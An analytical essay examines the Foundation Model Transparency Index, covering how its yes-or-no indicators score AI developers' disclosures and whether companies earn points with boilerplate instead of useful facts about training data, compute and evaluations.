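# Checklist compliance and useful disclosure in AI transparency scores

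## What transparency scores measure and who reads them

Transparency scores rate AI developers on how much they publish about their models, including the data and computing power used to build them, the tests the developers ran, and the rules for using them. Outside researchers check which items on a list each developer has disclosed and add up the results. If a developer can raise its score with uninformative text, a high score may reflect little more than effort spent on the checklist. The questions are how far that has happened and whether scores predict what researchers, forecasters and regulators can find out about how a developer trained a model.

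Statements about training data vary widely in how much they reveal. The examples here come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), a 100-item scorecard that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes with partners at other universities. OpenAI wrote that the training data for its o3 model included "information that is publicly available on the internet", along with material from partners, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records no point for that answer because the scorers found the exact methods unclear. OpenAI disclosed nothing on the separate item about public datasets. IBM's answer to that item, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, lists its five largest sources: FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, IBM's own web crawls, StarCoderdata and GitHub Clean. IBM also gives a total of 12 trillion tokens (the word fragments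 that language models process) and estimates that 80% of the non-code documents are in English. It doesn't give the size of each dataset, but anyone can download the public ones and search them.

Boilerplate is text so general that it would be equally true of most developers, so a reader learns almost nothing about this one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, says that the company trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them. The older o3 sentence is a little better because it at least shows that the training data included user data. A disclosure is useful if it lets a particular reader answer a question, narrow an estimate or run a check that was not possible before. Readers have different needs, so IBM's list may help a publisher looking for its own articles but not someone estimating an electricity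 bill.

### The facts about training

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a wide range of data, that serves as the base for many products, such as chatbots and coding tools. Four kinds of facts describe how a developer made one.

The first two are where the training data came from (public datasets, web crawling, licences, users, paid workers or other AI models) and how much there was. Another is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The last is the sequence of training stages. A language model typically learns first from a large body of text, then from further rounds that teach it to follow instructions, to reason or to refuse certain requests. A developer that describes only the first stage therefore leaves out much of what shapes the model's behaviour.

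Compute is the easiest of these to turn into a number. IBM started from GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip running for one hour. Its final training run for Granite 3.0 8B took 832,102 GPU-hours, and IBM measured about 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour. Multiplying the two gives 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP. Experiments and the other models in the same family brought the total to about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly nine times as much, so it matters a good deal whether a developer publishes the figure for the final run or the total.

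### How the Index produces a score

In social science, an index is a single number that combines many small measurements to represent something hard to measure directly. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a familiar example. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to AI companies. It scores each company on one flagship model, using 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions worth one point each.

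The indicators fall into three domains. In the current list, 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into building a model, such as data, labour, computing power and methods. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover its use, from acceptable-use policies to incident reporting. Every indicator has a threshold, the minimum a developer must disclose to earn the point. For training compute, the developer must give a figure to one significant digit and describe how it measured or estimated the figure. The Index team also supplies an example of a passing answer.

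*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent round, in which the researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six more that the team considered too significant to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers compiled reports from public documents, while an AI agent searched for anything they had missed. The rest, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply.

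Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. This is good evidence that scorers can apply the thresholds consistently, but it doesn't measure whether a passing answer is worth reading. A company's total score is the number of indicators it was awarded, out of 100. Each company then received its provisional scores and could dispute them or add information. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points during this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

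Companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the team compiled. Part of the gap comes from facts that only an insider could supply, and part probably comes from companies willing to report being more open in the first place. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on inherently public things, such as released model weights or a change log, where writing one's own report should give little advantage. The self-reporting companies still scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5. An outsider cannot easily separate openness from effort in any one company's total.

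The sum also gives every indicator equal weight. OpenAI earned a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how site owners can block it. IBM earned a point for disclosing its training compute, which only one other company, Writer, did.

A high transparency score does not show that a developer behaves well, because by design a developer earns the same point for disclosing a bad practice as for disclosing a good one. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the scored report on IBM's Granite model from the 2024 edition, the note on harmful training data states that a developer earns the point if it reports doing no filtering at all. Under similar provisions in the 2025 rules, a company that reports low wages for its data workers scores the same as one that reports high wages, and a company can earn that point by disclosing that it does not know how those workers fare. This is defensible, since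 it is important for readers to know that a developer does no filtering.

### Three editions, three averages

The Index has appeared three times, with average scores of 37, 58 and 40.69. The indicators, the companies and the reporting method all changed between editions, so these averages are not directly comparable.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
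| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 reworked, 55 new |
| Source of information | Public documents that the team found | Reports from the developers | 7 company reports, 6 compiled by the team |

Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from the new reporting method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the indicators and thresholds of the first edition but had developers submit reports, which could include facts not yet public. On average, each developer released new information on 16.6 indicators. Readers benefited from these disclosures, which the 2023 method could not have recorded because it relied on searching public sources.

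The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the university's announcement of the third edition, presents it as a decline in transparency, and some evidence supports this. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points, and some withdrew facts they had previously disclosed. OpenAI, for example, no longer names its compute provider. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped, from 74% to 30%. But the index team had also tightened several thresholds, after earlier editions gave points for answers too vague to be useful, and had added companies that disclose very little. The 17-point drop reflects all of these changes, so it does not show how much transparency declined.

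Scores are safer to compare within one edition than across editions. In 2025, IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Seven companies scored between 26 (Alibaba) and 46 (Anthropic), Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Scores differ most on the upstream indicators, which are closest to how a developer trained its model. IBM earned all 34, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and the average was 9.2. The average on the downstream indicators was 17.8 out of 36, so a middling total can come largely from usage policies and similar documents.

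No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026; Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 edition. The latest published scores therefore cover models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, whose developers have since released successors.

Newer scorecards rank companies differently because they use different questions. *Silent Updates* (2026) rates nine providers on what they disclose about changes to a model after release. The average was 44.4% of the available points, and OpenAI ranked first, compared with seventh of thirteen on the Index. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, applies 21 questions drawn from the EU AI Act's documentation criteria to 39 models, which scored 64.1% on average. Since the questions differ, these percentages are not estimates of the same quantity.

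The Index is meant to influence AI companies as well as measure them, and Wan and colleagues describe it as one of the mechanisms that shape how those companies behave. This exposes it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people gain by raising it. Developers know the indicators and thresholds in advance and have sample answers to follow. It is unclear how strongly they are tempted to write answers just to score points. The five large companies in the Index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, that temptation may be greatest for companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which hold the top three places.

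### Three readers

**A forecaster** who projects the pace of AI progress from trends in training compute might want to know how many operations it took to train GPT-6 Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* relays OpenAI's statement that it used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. To calculate the total, the forecaster also needs the length of the run and the number of operations each chip performed per hour. A four-month run uses four times as much compute as a one-month run on the same chips at the same speed. The 2025 Index is generally little help with the largest models, because the developers thought to use the most compute also disclose the least about it.

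**A researcher** may want to check a developer's report that its model answers 90% of the questions on a mathematics test. The model could score that high because it learned the mathematics or because the questions were in its training data. To tell which, the researcher needs the train-test overlap, the share of test questions that also appeared in the training data. Rerunning the test can confirm the 90%, but it can't show how much of the score comes from memorization. In the 2025 edition, twelve of the thirteen companies published capability results, and two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts for rerunning the tests. None of the companies adequately disclosed the overlap.

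**A regulator or rights holder** asks what data a developer used. A newspaper, for example, may want to know whether its archive is in the training set and on what terms. The Index has indicators for this, and California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require developers to publish a training-data summary, a description of the data used for training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, places the text data in the highest size band, above 10 trillion tokens, and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It describes the most relevant crawled sites by type, such as research repositories and government resources, but lists no domains. The newspaper can learn from the summary which crawler to block in future, but not whether OpenAI has already used its archive.

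## How a vague answer can earn a point

The rule for awarding a point on the Index is a simple comparison. If d is the quality of a developer's disclosure and t is the indicator's threshold, the score s is:

s = 1 if d ≥ t

s = 0 if d < t

In practice, a threshold is a short list of things an answer must contain, such as the type and amount of hardware, and the scorers check whether they are there. Nobody measures d as a number, but the notation makes it easier to see how much information the rule discards. The table below applies three thresholds to four possible answers about training hardware, with made-up quality ratings from 0 to 10.

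| Answer | Quality (d) | Score if t = 1 | Score if t = 5 | Score if t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "We use modern AI chips" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approximate total, with a rough split between chip makers | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact number of each type of chip | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest threshold gives boilerplate the same score as an exact count. The middle threshold gives boilerplate no point, but scores the rough answer the same as the exact one. The highest threshold scores the rough answer the same as no answer. Because the score is a single yes-or-no decision, it hides some differences between answers wherever the Index team sets the threshold.

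Both of the better answers in the table have real counterparts from AI21 Labs. In 2024 the company disclosed training its Jurassic-2 model on "768 NVIDIA A100s and 2048 TPUv4s" (TPUs are Google's AI chips). A reader could look up the speed of each chip and multiply to find the combined speed. In 2025, for its newer Jamba model, the company gave a total of about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. Wan and colleagues point out that the second answer is less precise and that the score did not change. A reader can work out that AI21 used about 900 Nvidia chips, but these were a mixture of A100s and H100s in unknown proportions. An H100 has roughly three times the peak speed of an A100, so the combined speed of the 900 chips could lie anywhere within a threefold range.

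The old indicator for capabilities set too low a threshold. A developer earned the point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues mention a description as broad as "text generation" among the disclosures "that were not useful" but still earned points. Every language model generates text, so a reader who already knows the product is a language model learns nothing from this description.

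Stanford CRFM chose yes-or-no scoring, according to its 2023 paper, because a narrow criterion leaves less room for a scorer's judgment and simple indicators are less likely to overlap. The two scorers agreed on 85.2% of decisions that year, but they would have agreed on about 55% by chance because most scores were zeros. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67, meaning the scorers got about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The team acknowledged that binary scoring could leave out valuable information that a more complex scheme would capture. It accepted this loss in exchange for consistency, which is a reasonable choice for a small team making 1,000 decisions.

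### The 2023 critique

Within a month of the first edition, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a long rebuttal on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open language models. An earlier version, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), ran in Lambert's newsletter. All four disclosed that they had a stake in the matter because they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the ten models in the Index, or belonged to institutions that had.

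In its technical report for GPT-4, for example, OpenAI declined to give details of the model's architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. It still earned half the points for "Methods" and half for "Model Basics", and its total score of 48 put it third among the ten developers.

OpenAI earned two of the four Methods indicators in the 2023 paper. It earned the two about the stages of training and the objective of each stage, and missed the two about software frameworks and dependencies. Its report outlined the stages and objectives, saying that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next word in a document and then tuned it using human feedback. A reader would probably have guessed this, because it was the standard way to train a chatbot in 2023.

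Six of the ten developers earned the point for training stages, while Cohere, AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon did not. The indicator separated companies that had confirmed they used the usual training process from those that had described nothing. It did not show how OpenAI's training differed from Anthropic's or Meta's. The critics argued that an index built for researchers would have given GPT-4 a zero overall. This seems too harsh, since confirming what readers had guessed has some value, but they were right that the index gave points for boilerplate.

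The critics also objected to how the Index divided its points among disclosures. Machine learning researchers usually call a project transparent if it releases the model, the training data and the evaluation procedures. By the critics' estimate, a developer that concentrated on these could score as low as 30 out of 100. Releasing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone to run it, earned one point. Giving outsiders access to the training data earned two, so what the critics called the "two most fundamental questions" about a model's transparency were worth three points in total.

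The first version of the critique overlooked the point that the Index gives for model weights, and the critics corrected this. The Index authors replied that a developer with open weights scores on six indicators, including those for a versioning protocol, a change log and a deprecation policy. The critics then checked GPT-4, whose weights are secret, and found that it had scored on five of the six.

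Both counts are accurate. The authors' count includes every point that an open developer collects, while the critics' count includes the points that a closed developer would gain by opening up. The critics' count is the relevant one for judging whether the Index rewards openness, and it comes to one point. This has changed little in the 2025 list, which has one indicator for open weights, one for outside access to the training data, and a new one for describing the data in enough detail that others could replicate it.

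Whether one point is too few depends on the reader. A researcher who has the weights can test the model directly, which may be more useful than dozens of policy documents. But weights don't show which books or websites went into the training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights, and all three scored in the bottom half of the 2025 Index. For someone trying to learn how a developer trained its model, the low point value of data access is the more serious problem.

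The 2023 Index brought some gradation back into yes-or-no scoring by sometimes listing two or three indicators on the same topic, with rising standards. For example, one indicator was whether outsiders could query the training data, and another was whether they could access it directly. With three indicators, a developer can earn anything from 0 to 3 points on a topic, so the topic has four levels instead of two. But it then counts three times as much towards the total as a topic with one indicator. The critics also objected that the Index paper never discussed this side effect.

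The 2023 results for data access bear them out. BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2 earned both points, and the other eight models earned neither. The second indicator doubled the weight of data access without separating any two developers. (In this case the doubling favoured something that the critics thought the Index undervalued.)

Good disclosures could also fail to earn points. If the 2023 team overlooked a paper, the developer got no credit for what the paper disclosed. The critics say the BLOOMZ paper named the owner of the computers used for training but earned no point for it on the Index. They rescored BLOOMZ at 85, and although they are connected to the project, it is easy to check whether the team missed a document.

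Some questions did not suit BLOOMZ. The critics counted more than ten that assume a commercial service that stores user data, and BLOOMZ lost points on seven of them. The Index authors told the critics that a developer could earn such points by disclosing that it does not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might hold against them. The Index authors' position has some merit, because a reader can't always tell whether silence means that a practice doesn't exist. But it also means that a one-line denial earns as much as a detailed policy.

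Lambert reports that Shayne Longpre, one of the Index authors, privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them. In their critique, Lambert and his co-authors also predicted that companies would add staff to write documents for the checklist. Lambert later reviewed the 2025 indicators for the Index team, and several changes in that edition address problems he and his co-authors had raised.

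### What the 2025 revision changed

Stanford CRFM says the stricter thresholds are meant to ensure "that disclosures provide useful information". Many of the 55 new indicators cover subjects that mattered less in 2023, such as synthetic data (training data that other AI models generate) and the protocols that let AI agents work with other software. Others cover the company itself, such as its organization chart and whistleblower policy. The changes that affect vague answers are in the reworked indicators and the rules for applying them.

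One change in 2025 was to merge easy points into harder ones. In 2023, "Model Basics" had six indicators, and a developer could earn points there for disclosing easily visible facts, such as the kinds of input and output its model handles. In 2025, a single indicator covers input, output, size, components and architecture, and a developer must disclose all of them to earn the point. OpenAI earned three of the six points with GPT-4, but none of the four points for model information with o3. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI also earned none. A drawback of the stricter rule is that a company that fully describes its model's architecture but withholds its size gets nothing on this indicator.

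The team also clarified its standard for reproducible evaluations. A developer must now publish the code and the exact prompts it gave the model. Only IBM met this standard for its risk evaluations, and no company met it for tests of its safety measures. This change protects against boilerplate better than the other 2025 changes, because a developer can't pass with a well-written paragraph. A scorer can see whether the files exist, and an outsider can try to run them.

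The team also lowered other thresholds. Companies had disclosed nothing on some topics in earlier editions, so after talking to them, the team asked for only the five largest data sources by volume instead of all of them, and was lenient about how companies ranked them. Readers learn far more from five named sources than from "publicly available data", but a developer can earn full marks without mentioning its sixth-largest source, or a small set of expert-written mathematics problems that had a large effect on the model. Even with this easier question, only IBM named its licensed data sources, although the press has reported licensing deals involving several of the other companies.

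### Credit for facts a developer doesn't have

The 2023 critics pointed out that a company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. Questions about energy and carbon therefore penalized smaller developers. Under the 2025 rules, a developer can earn a point on these questions by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming the party it depends on for it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team will generally award the point as long as the developer is clear about the obligation.

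There is a good case for this rule. Without it, a company would lose points for something outside its control and might be tempted to make up an estimate. Readers also learn from the answer that they can stop searching the developer's documents, and regulators learn which cloud company to ask. Mentioning a supplier isn't always enough to earn a point. AI21 Labs disclosed figures for training compute, energy and carbon in 2024. In 2025 it withheld them, wrote instead that its compute providers had "active sustainability and carbon offset programs", and earned no points for energy or carbon.

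The case against crediting companies for saying they lack information is that the total score no longer shows whether readers received that information. For example, according to Wan and colleagues, no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Yet Writer earned all five points for usage data, including the one for the amount of usage, and IBM earned four. Both had disclosed that they lack key information about what their business customers do with the models. Anthropic earned three, even though Wan and colleagues call it a leader in this area for publishing an analysis of one million conversations. The credit for missing information probably explains much of why Writer and IBM scored higher than Anthropic.

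Something similar seems to have happened with licensed data. AI21 Labs earned eleven of the twelve points for data acquisition, so it missed at most one of the two indicators on licensed data, which cover the sources and the payment. It says it licenses data from third parties, but Wan and colleagues report that only IBM disclosed its licensed sources. AI21 must therefore have earned at least one of the two points without naming its data suppliers. The rule on contracts is a likely explanation, since licensing agreements often contain confidentiality clauses.

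A contract is a weaker excuse for withholding information than not knowing it. A developer helps write its own agreements and could ask for the right to name its suppliers. It could also agree to more secrecy than it needs and still earn the point. Google declined to disclose its training compute because the figure could reveal trade secrets, and it earned no point. The difference makes sense when judging how forthcoming each company was, but neither answer gives readers the information they wanted.

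### Could boilerplate still pass?

Comparing the old and new standards gives a rough test. The old copyright standard comes from Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources* page, which reproduces the earlier indicators.

| Topic | Old standard | 2025 standard | Can boilerplate pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Any clear description of several capabilities | A list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimized for in post-training | Possibly |
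| Reproducing evaluations | No settled standard | Published code and prompts | No |
| Rights in training data | Copyright status for some meaningful breakdown of the data, even if incomplete | No indicator for copyright status; the five largest licensed sources and details of payment | Not easily, but the contract rule offers another way to earn the points |

Post-training means the later stages of training. The new capabilities standard is better than the old one because the developer must describe something it did. Saying that the model can write code won't pass, but saying that the developer trained it specifically to write code might. Seven of the thirteen companies met this standard. The others tended to list things their models do well without making clear whether the companies had trained the models to do them.

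A developer could write that it optimized its model for coding, mathematics, following instructions and using software tools. The list would be accurate, but it would also describe nearly every large language model released in the past two years. Whether it earns the point depends on how much detail the scorers require.

The copyright indicator shows that a lenient threshold can still be hard to meet. The scorers would accept an answer that fell short of legal standards if the developer broke its data down in some meaningful way. None of the ten developers earned the point in 2023, when several of them faced lawsuits over the copyright status of their data. The 2025 list drops this indicator and the one on personal information in the data.

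The first indicator on the 2025 list, which covers how a developer acquires data, shows most clearly that boilerplate can still earn a point. The notes offer seven options, including existing public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, user data and model-generated data. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* records a point for a single sentence in which the company says it uses publicly available data, data licensed from third parties, model-generated data, and data from its own products with users' permission.

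Stanford CRFM gave no point to OpenAI's answer for o3, quoted in the previous section, although it lists many of the same kinds of data as AI21's. Unlike AI21, OpenAI mentions human trainers but not data generated by models. The main difference is the phrasing. Most of AI21's sentence matches the options in the notes almost word for word, whereas OpenAI's "information that we partner with third parties to access" could describe a paid licence or some other arrangement. But AI21's "publicly available data" is ambiguous too, because it could mean ready-made datasets, data from the company's own web crawling, or both.

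A strict scorer could defend the two decisions, since AI21 committed itself to more of the listed methods. But a reader learns about the same amount from either answer. AI21's sentence is boilerplate that most large developers could publish unchanged.

The damage in this case is limited. A general sentence can earn the first point for data acquisition, but the other eleven indicators require more detail about particular methods, and OpenAI earned only one of those points while AI21 earned ten. However, AI21 earned none of the five points for the properties of its data, which include its size and its mix of languages and subjects. AI21 reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

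## Whether developers write to the checklist

The 2023 critics predicted how companies would respond to the Index, calling it a "mostly pay-to-win game" in the rebuttal that EleutherAI published. A company could win by hiring people to write public documents that mention each item on the checklist, which would "almost certainly provide little value to anyone". The critics expected this to favour large companies, which already have the staff, over independent researchers and new entrants. They also noted that a developer could score 82 just by copying what other companies already did, when the highest actual score was 54.

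The prediction is that companies will write to gain points and that readers will learn little from what they write. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a developer might publish its training compute only to gain a point, and a forecaster could still use the figure.

### A developer that maximizes points

Suppose a developer can take on 10 units of burden from disclosure, counting staff time, legal risk and any help to competitors. It can choose among three indicators. The burdens and values in this illustration are made up.

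| Indicator | Cost to the developer | Value to readers | Points | Points per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Stages of release | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Train-test overlap | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A developer that wants the highest score its budget allows publishes its terms of use and its release stages. These cost 3 of its 10 budget units, and the remaining 7 aren't enough to publish the train-test overlap as well. The developer earns two of the three points (67%), while readers get 2 of the 12 units of value (17%). Publishing only the overlap would have earned the developer one point (33%) and given readers 10 units of value (83%).

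Every indicator is worth one point, so the developer ranks them by 1/c, where c is the effort of disclosure, regardless of their value to readers. Readers lose more when the easiest disclosures are also the less valuable ones. If the easiest items were the most useful, a developer chasing points would serve its readers well. Even in this example, readers are better off than if the developer had published nothing. They lose out if the developer would otherwise have published the overlap, or if they take a score of 67% to mean that they know two-thirds of what matters.

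Actual scores look somewhat like what we would expect if developers wrote to the checklist. Wan and colleagues report that in 2025 every company earned the points for its terms of use and change log, and none earned the point for train-test overlap. But companies publish terms of use for legal reasons whether or not anyone scores them, so this pattern doesn't show that the Index changed their behaviour.

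*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail. The example above is the adversarial variant, in which someone who knows how the measure works exploits it for their own ends. The causal variant applies too. Open companies may tend to keep good change logs, but getting a secretive company to publish one doesn't make it open about its data. The regressional variant matters to anyone who picks the top scorer. A total score reflects both openness and skill at filling in forms, so the company in first place probably has an unusual amount of both. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for very high ones. This is hard to test on the Index because only IBM has ever scored above 85.

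### Three explanations for a rising score

A developer can raise its score by writing boilerplate, publishing new facts, or doing more to point scorers to information that was already public. Each explanation for a higher score leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where the gains should appear | What the added text should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Indicators that a general sentence can satisfy | Wording that would fit most developers |
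| New facts | Indicators that require figures, names or files | Details that readers could not find before |
| More effort on the form | Companies that write their own reports and reply to the scorers | Clearer statements of facts already public |

Stricter thresholds should also remove score gains that come from boilerplate and leave those that come from new facts. Both explanations can be partly true, since a company that puts more effort into the form may produce some of each.

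### The rise in 2024

The average score rose by 21 points between October 2023 and May 2024. The indicators and thresholds stayed the same, but the 2024 scores drew on reports from the developers. Three developers were scored on the same model both times. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. These differences reflect how much each company chose to tell the scoring team and how much the 2023 search had missed. OpenAI's one-point gain suggests that filling in the form is not enough by itself to raise a score by much.

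Much of the rise came from new information, which Bommasani and colleagues found on an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha roughly half of their points. Some of these disclosures were real facts that take only a sentence to state. For example, several companies told the team for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data.

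The gains were uneven across subjects. Developers earned 17% of the available points for compute in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Those points are hard to earn with boilerplate because most require a number or the name of a supplier. AI21 Labs reported using 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, which forecasters could compare with the figures for other models. Its estimate of carbon emissions was much less useful because it ranged from 2 to 300 tonnes.

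Over the same period, the share of points for data access, the subject that researchers care about most, fell from 20% to 7%. Few points were involved. Data access has two indicators, so the share fell from four of 20 possible points for ten developers to two of 28 for fourteen. BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2 had earned the four points in 2023. The 2024 edition scored the groups behind those two on different models, so the fall doesn't mean that anyone closed a dataset that had been open. The other developers added new information on many subjects but did not open their data.

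The 2024 results support the second and third explanations better than the first. Because the 2024 edition kept the old, looser thresholds, some of the rise must still be boilerplate, but the published averages don't show how much.

AI21 Labs' 2024 compute figure is still public, but the company withheld the figure for its newer model, so forecasters can't track how its compute changed between the two. Its total score fell from 75 to 66. If the company had cared only about points, it would probably have kept publishing a number it already knew how to estimate.

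### Copied formats in 2025

The sample answers were new in 2025. Wan and colleagues report that companies' answers became more alike as a result, and that almost all of IBM's follow the samples' format.

A copied format is weak evidence that an answer is empty, because a company can add specific facts to a sample answer. The sample for licensed data, for example, is "We license data from only three sources: A, B, and C." IBM kept the sentence and replaced the letters with the names of its suppliers. A better test is to remove the words that came from the sample and ask whether the rest would be equally true of most developers. The table applies this test to six answers that each earned a point, taken from Stanford CRFM's report on IBM and *Writer Transparency Report*.

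| Indicator | Company | What the answer adds to the sample | Would it fit most developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed data sources | IBM | Four suppliers: OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE and Scale | No |
| Payment for licensed data | IBM | Three suppliers receive a licence fee; a contract forbids details about Webhose | Mostly |
| Synthetic data sources | IBM | Five named models, three of them from other companies | No |
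| Synthetic data sources | Writer | An unnamed in-house model | Yes |
| Languages in the data | Writer | 82% English, 5.3% Spanish and so on, with the name of the tool that identified them | No |
| Purpose of data processing | Writer | Nothing | Yes |

The two answers on synthetic data show that the format matters little. Both companies began with the sample's wording. IBM then named the models, such as Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which researchers can download to study the kind of text it produces. Writer described its source as a model built to produce synthetic data, which adds almost nothing to the question.

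Writer's answer on the purpose of data processing is boilerplate. The sample lists six purposes, such as "removes toxic data", and Writer repeated five of them almost word for word. The question asks for the purpose of each processing method, but Writer didn't match the purposes to its methods. One purpose, improving the integrity of evaluations, doesn't clearly fit any of the five methods Writer describes elsewhere. IBM matched each of its eight purposes to a step, but four of the purposes are the same sentence about improving data quality.

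Yet Writer describes the methods themselves in detail. It names the technique it used to find near-duplicate documents and explains how it standardized legal citations and dates. It gave nearly the same text for two indicators, one on the methods and one on how it carried them out, and earned both points. A reader who saw only the total would count this one good disclosure as two.

The closest copying is in Writer's answer about outside testing before release. The sample names METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and says that METR controls the release of its results but must show them to the developer first. Writer replaced METR with BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ranks models on how well they operate software tools, and kept the terms almost unchanged. The answer identifies an outside party, but a reader can't tell whether the leaderboard works under those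 terms or Writer just copied them from the sample. The scorers gave Writer the point, although they wrote on the next indicator that it was unclear what risk evaluations the leaderboard carries out.

### Figures that readers can check

Writer's and IBM's answers on compute also follow the samples and contain the most useful facts in either report. Writer said its final training run used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and took about 340,000 GPU-hours on 512 chips over four weeks. The last three figures agree, because 512 chips running for 28 days come to about 344,000 GPU-hours.

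The compute figure fits less well. Dividing it by the GPU-hours gives about 980 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is close to the maximum speed of an H100 in the number format commonly used for training, and training runs are usually much slower than the maximum. IBM measured about 190 trillion on the same type of chip. Unless Writer trained in a faster, less precise format, at least one of its figures is probably wrong. Writer also says in one answer that it used both A100s and H100s, and in the next that it used only H100s. IBM's figures have a smaller discrepancy. Its 832,102 GPU-hours would take 768 chips about 45 days, but IBM says the training lasted 120. The run may have stopped at times or used fewer chips.

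Both companies earned full points for these answers because no threshold requires the figures to agree with one another. The apparent errors are still a sign of useful disclosure, since an outsider can find them only because the companies published specific numbers rather than boilerplate.

Some of the resulting points add less than they seem to. Writer estimated its energy use by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed 0.4 kilowatts per chip. It then multiplied that energy figure by the US grid's average carbon intensity to estimate emissions, and by a water-use rate from the literature to estimate water consumption. These estimates earned three points, but anyone with the GPU-hours could have made them. IBM also used national averages for carbon, but it measured water use at its own data centre and found 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour, about fourteen times the 0.2 that Writer had assumed.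 Because actual use can differ this much from a general figure, a measurement is more useful to readers than an estimate, but each earned one point.

Stanford CRFM (2025) lists the scored model as Granite 3.3, but the figures in IBM's answers for compute, energy and risk tests are for Granite 3.0. They leave out any further training that the later versions received.

### Points for very little

IBM earned five of its 34 upstream points with two denials. It said that it doesn't train on data from its customers, which covered two indicators, and that it acquired no new human-generated data, which covered three more. For two of those three, it wrote only "Not applicable" and a reference to question 9, although one of the two was question 9 itself. The denials are informative if they are accurate. But Scale AI appears in the Index's notes as a possible source of new human-generated data, and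 IBM lists Scale among its licensed suppliers. The denial and the supplier list could both be accurate if IBM bought existing datasets, which IBM could have clarified with a short explanation.

Writer earned the point for the treatment of data workers by saying that it didn't know how its suppliers treated them. To explain why, it only repeated that it was "not aware of their data labor practices", and the scorers accepted this as a reason. Elsewhere in the report, Writer described in some detail the instructions its annotators received, so it did know something about their work.

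The two reports also show that a score can depend on wording. One indicator requires risk test results from before and after a developer trained the model to be safer, but a developer that "does not mitigate risk in this way" also earns the point. Writer used that phrase and earned nothing, because it had said earlier that it did use training to reduce risks. IBM had said the same about its own model, but it explained that it couldn't usefully test the version from before that training, and it earned the point. Neither company published a comparison, yet Wan and colleagues count IBM among three companies that disclose how well their safety measures work. IBM gave the same text for the next indicator, on whether outsiders could reproduce such a comparison, and earned nothing because the exemption there was narrower.

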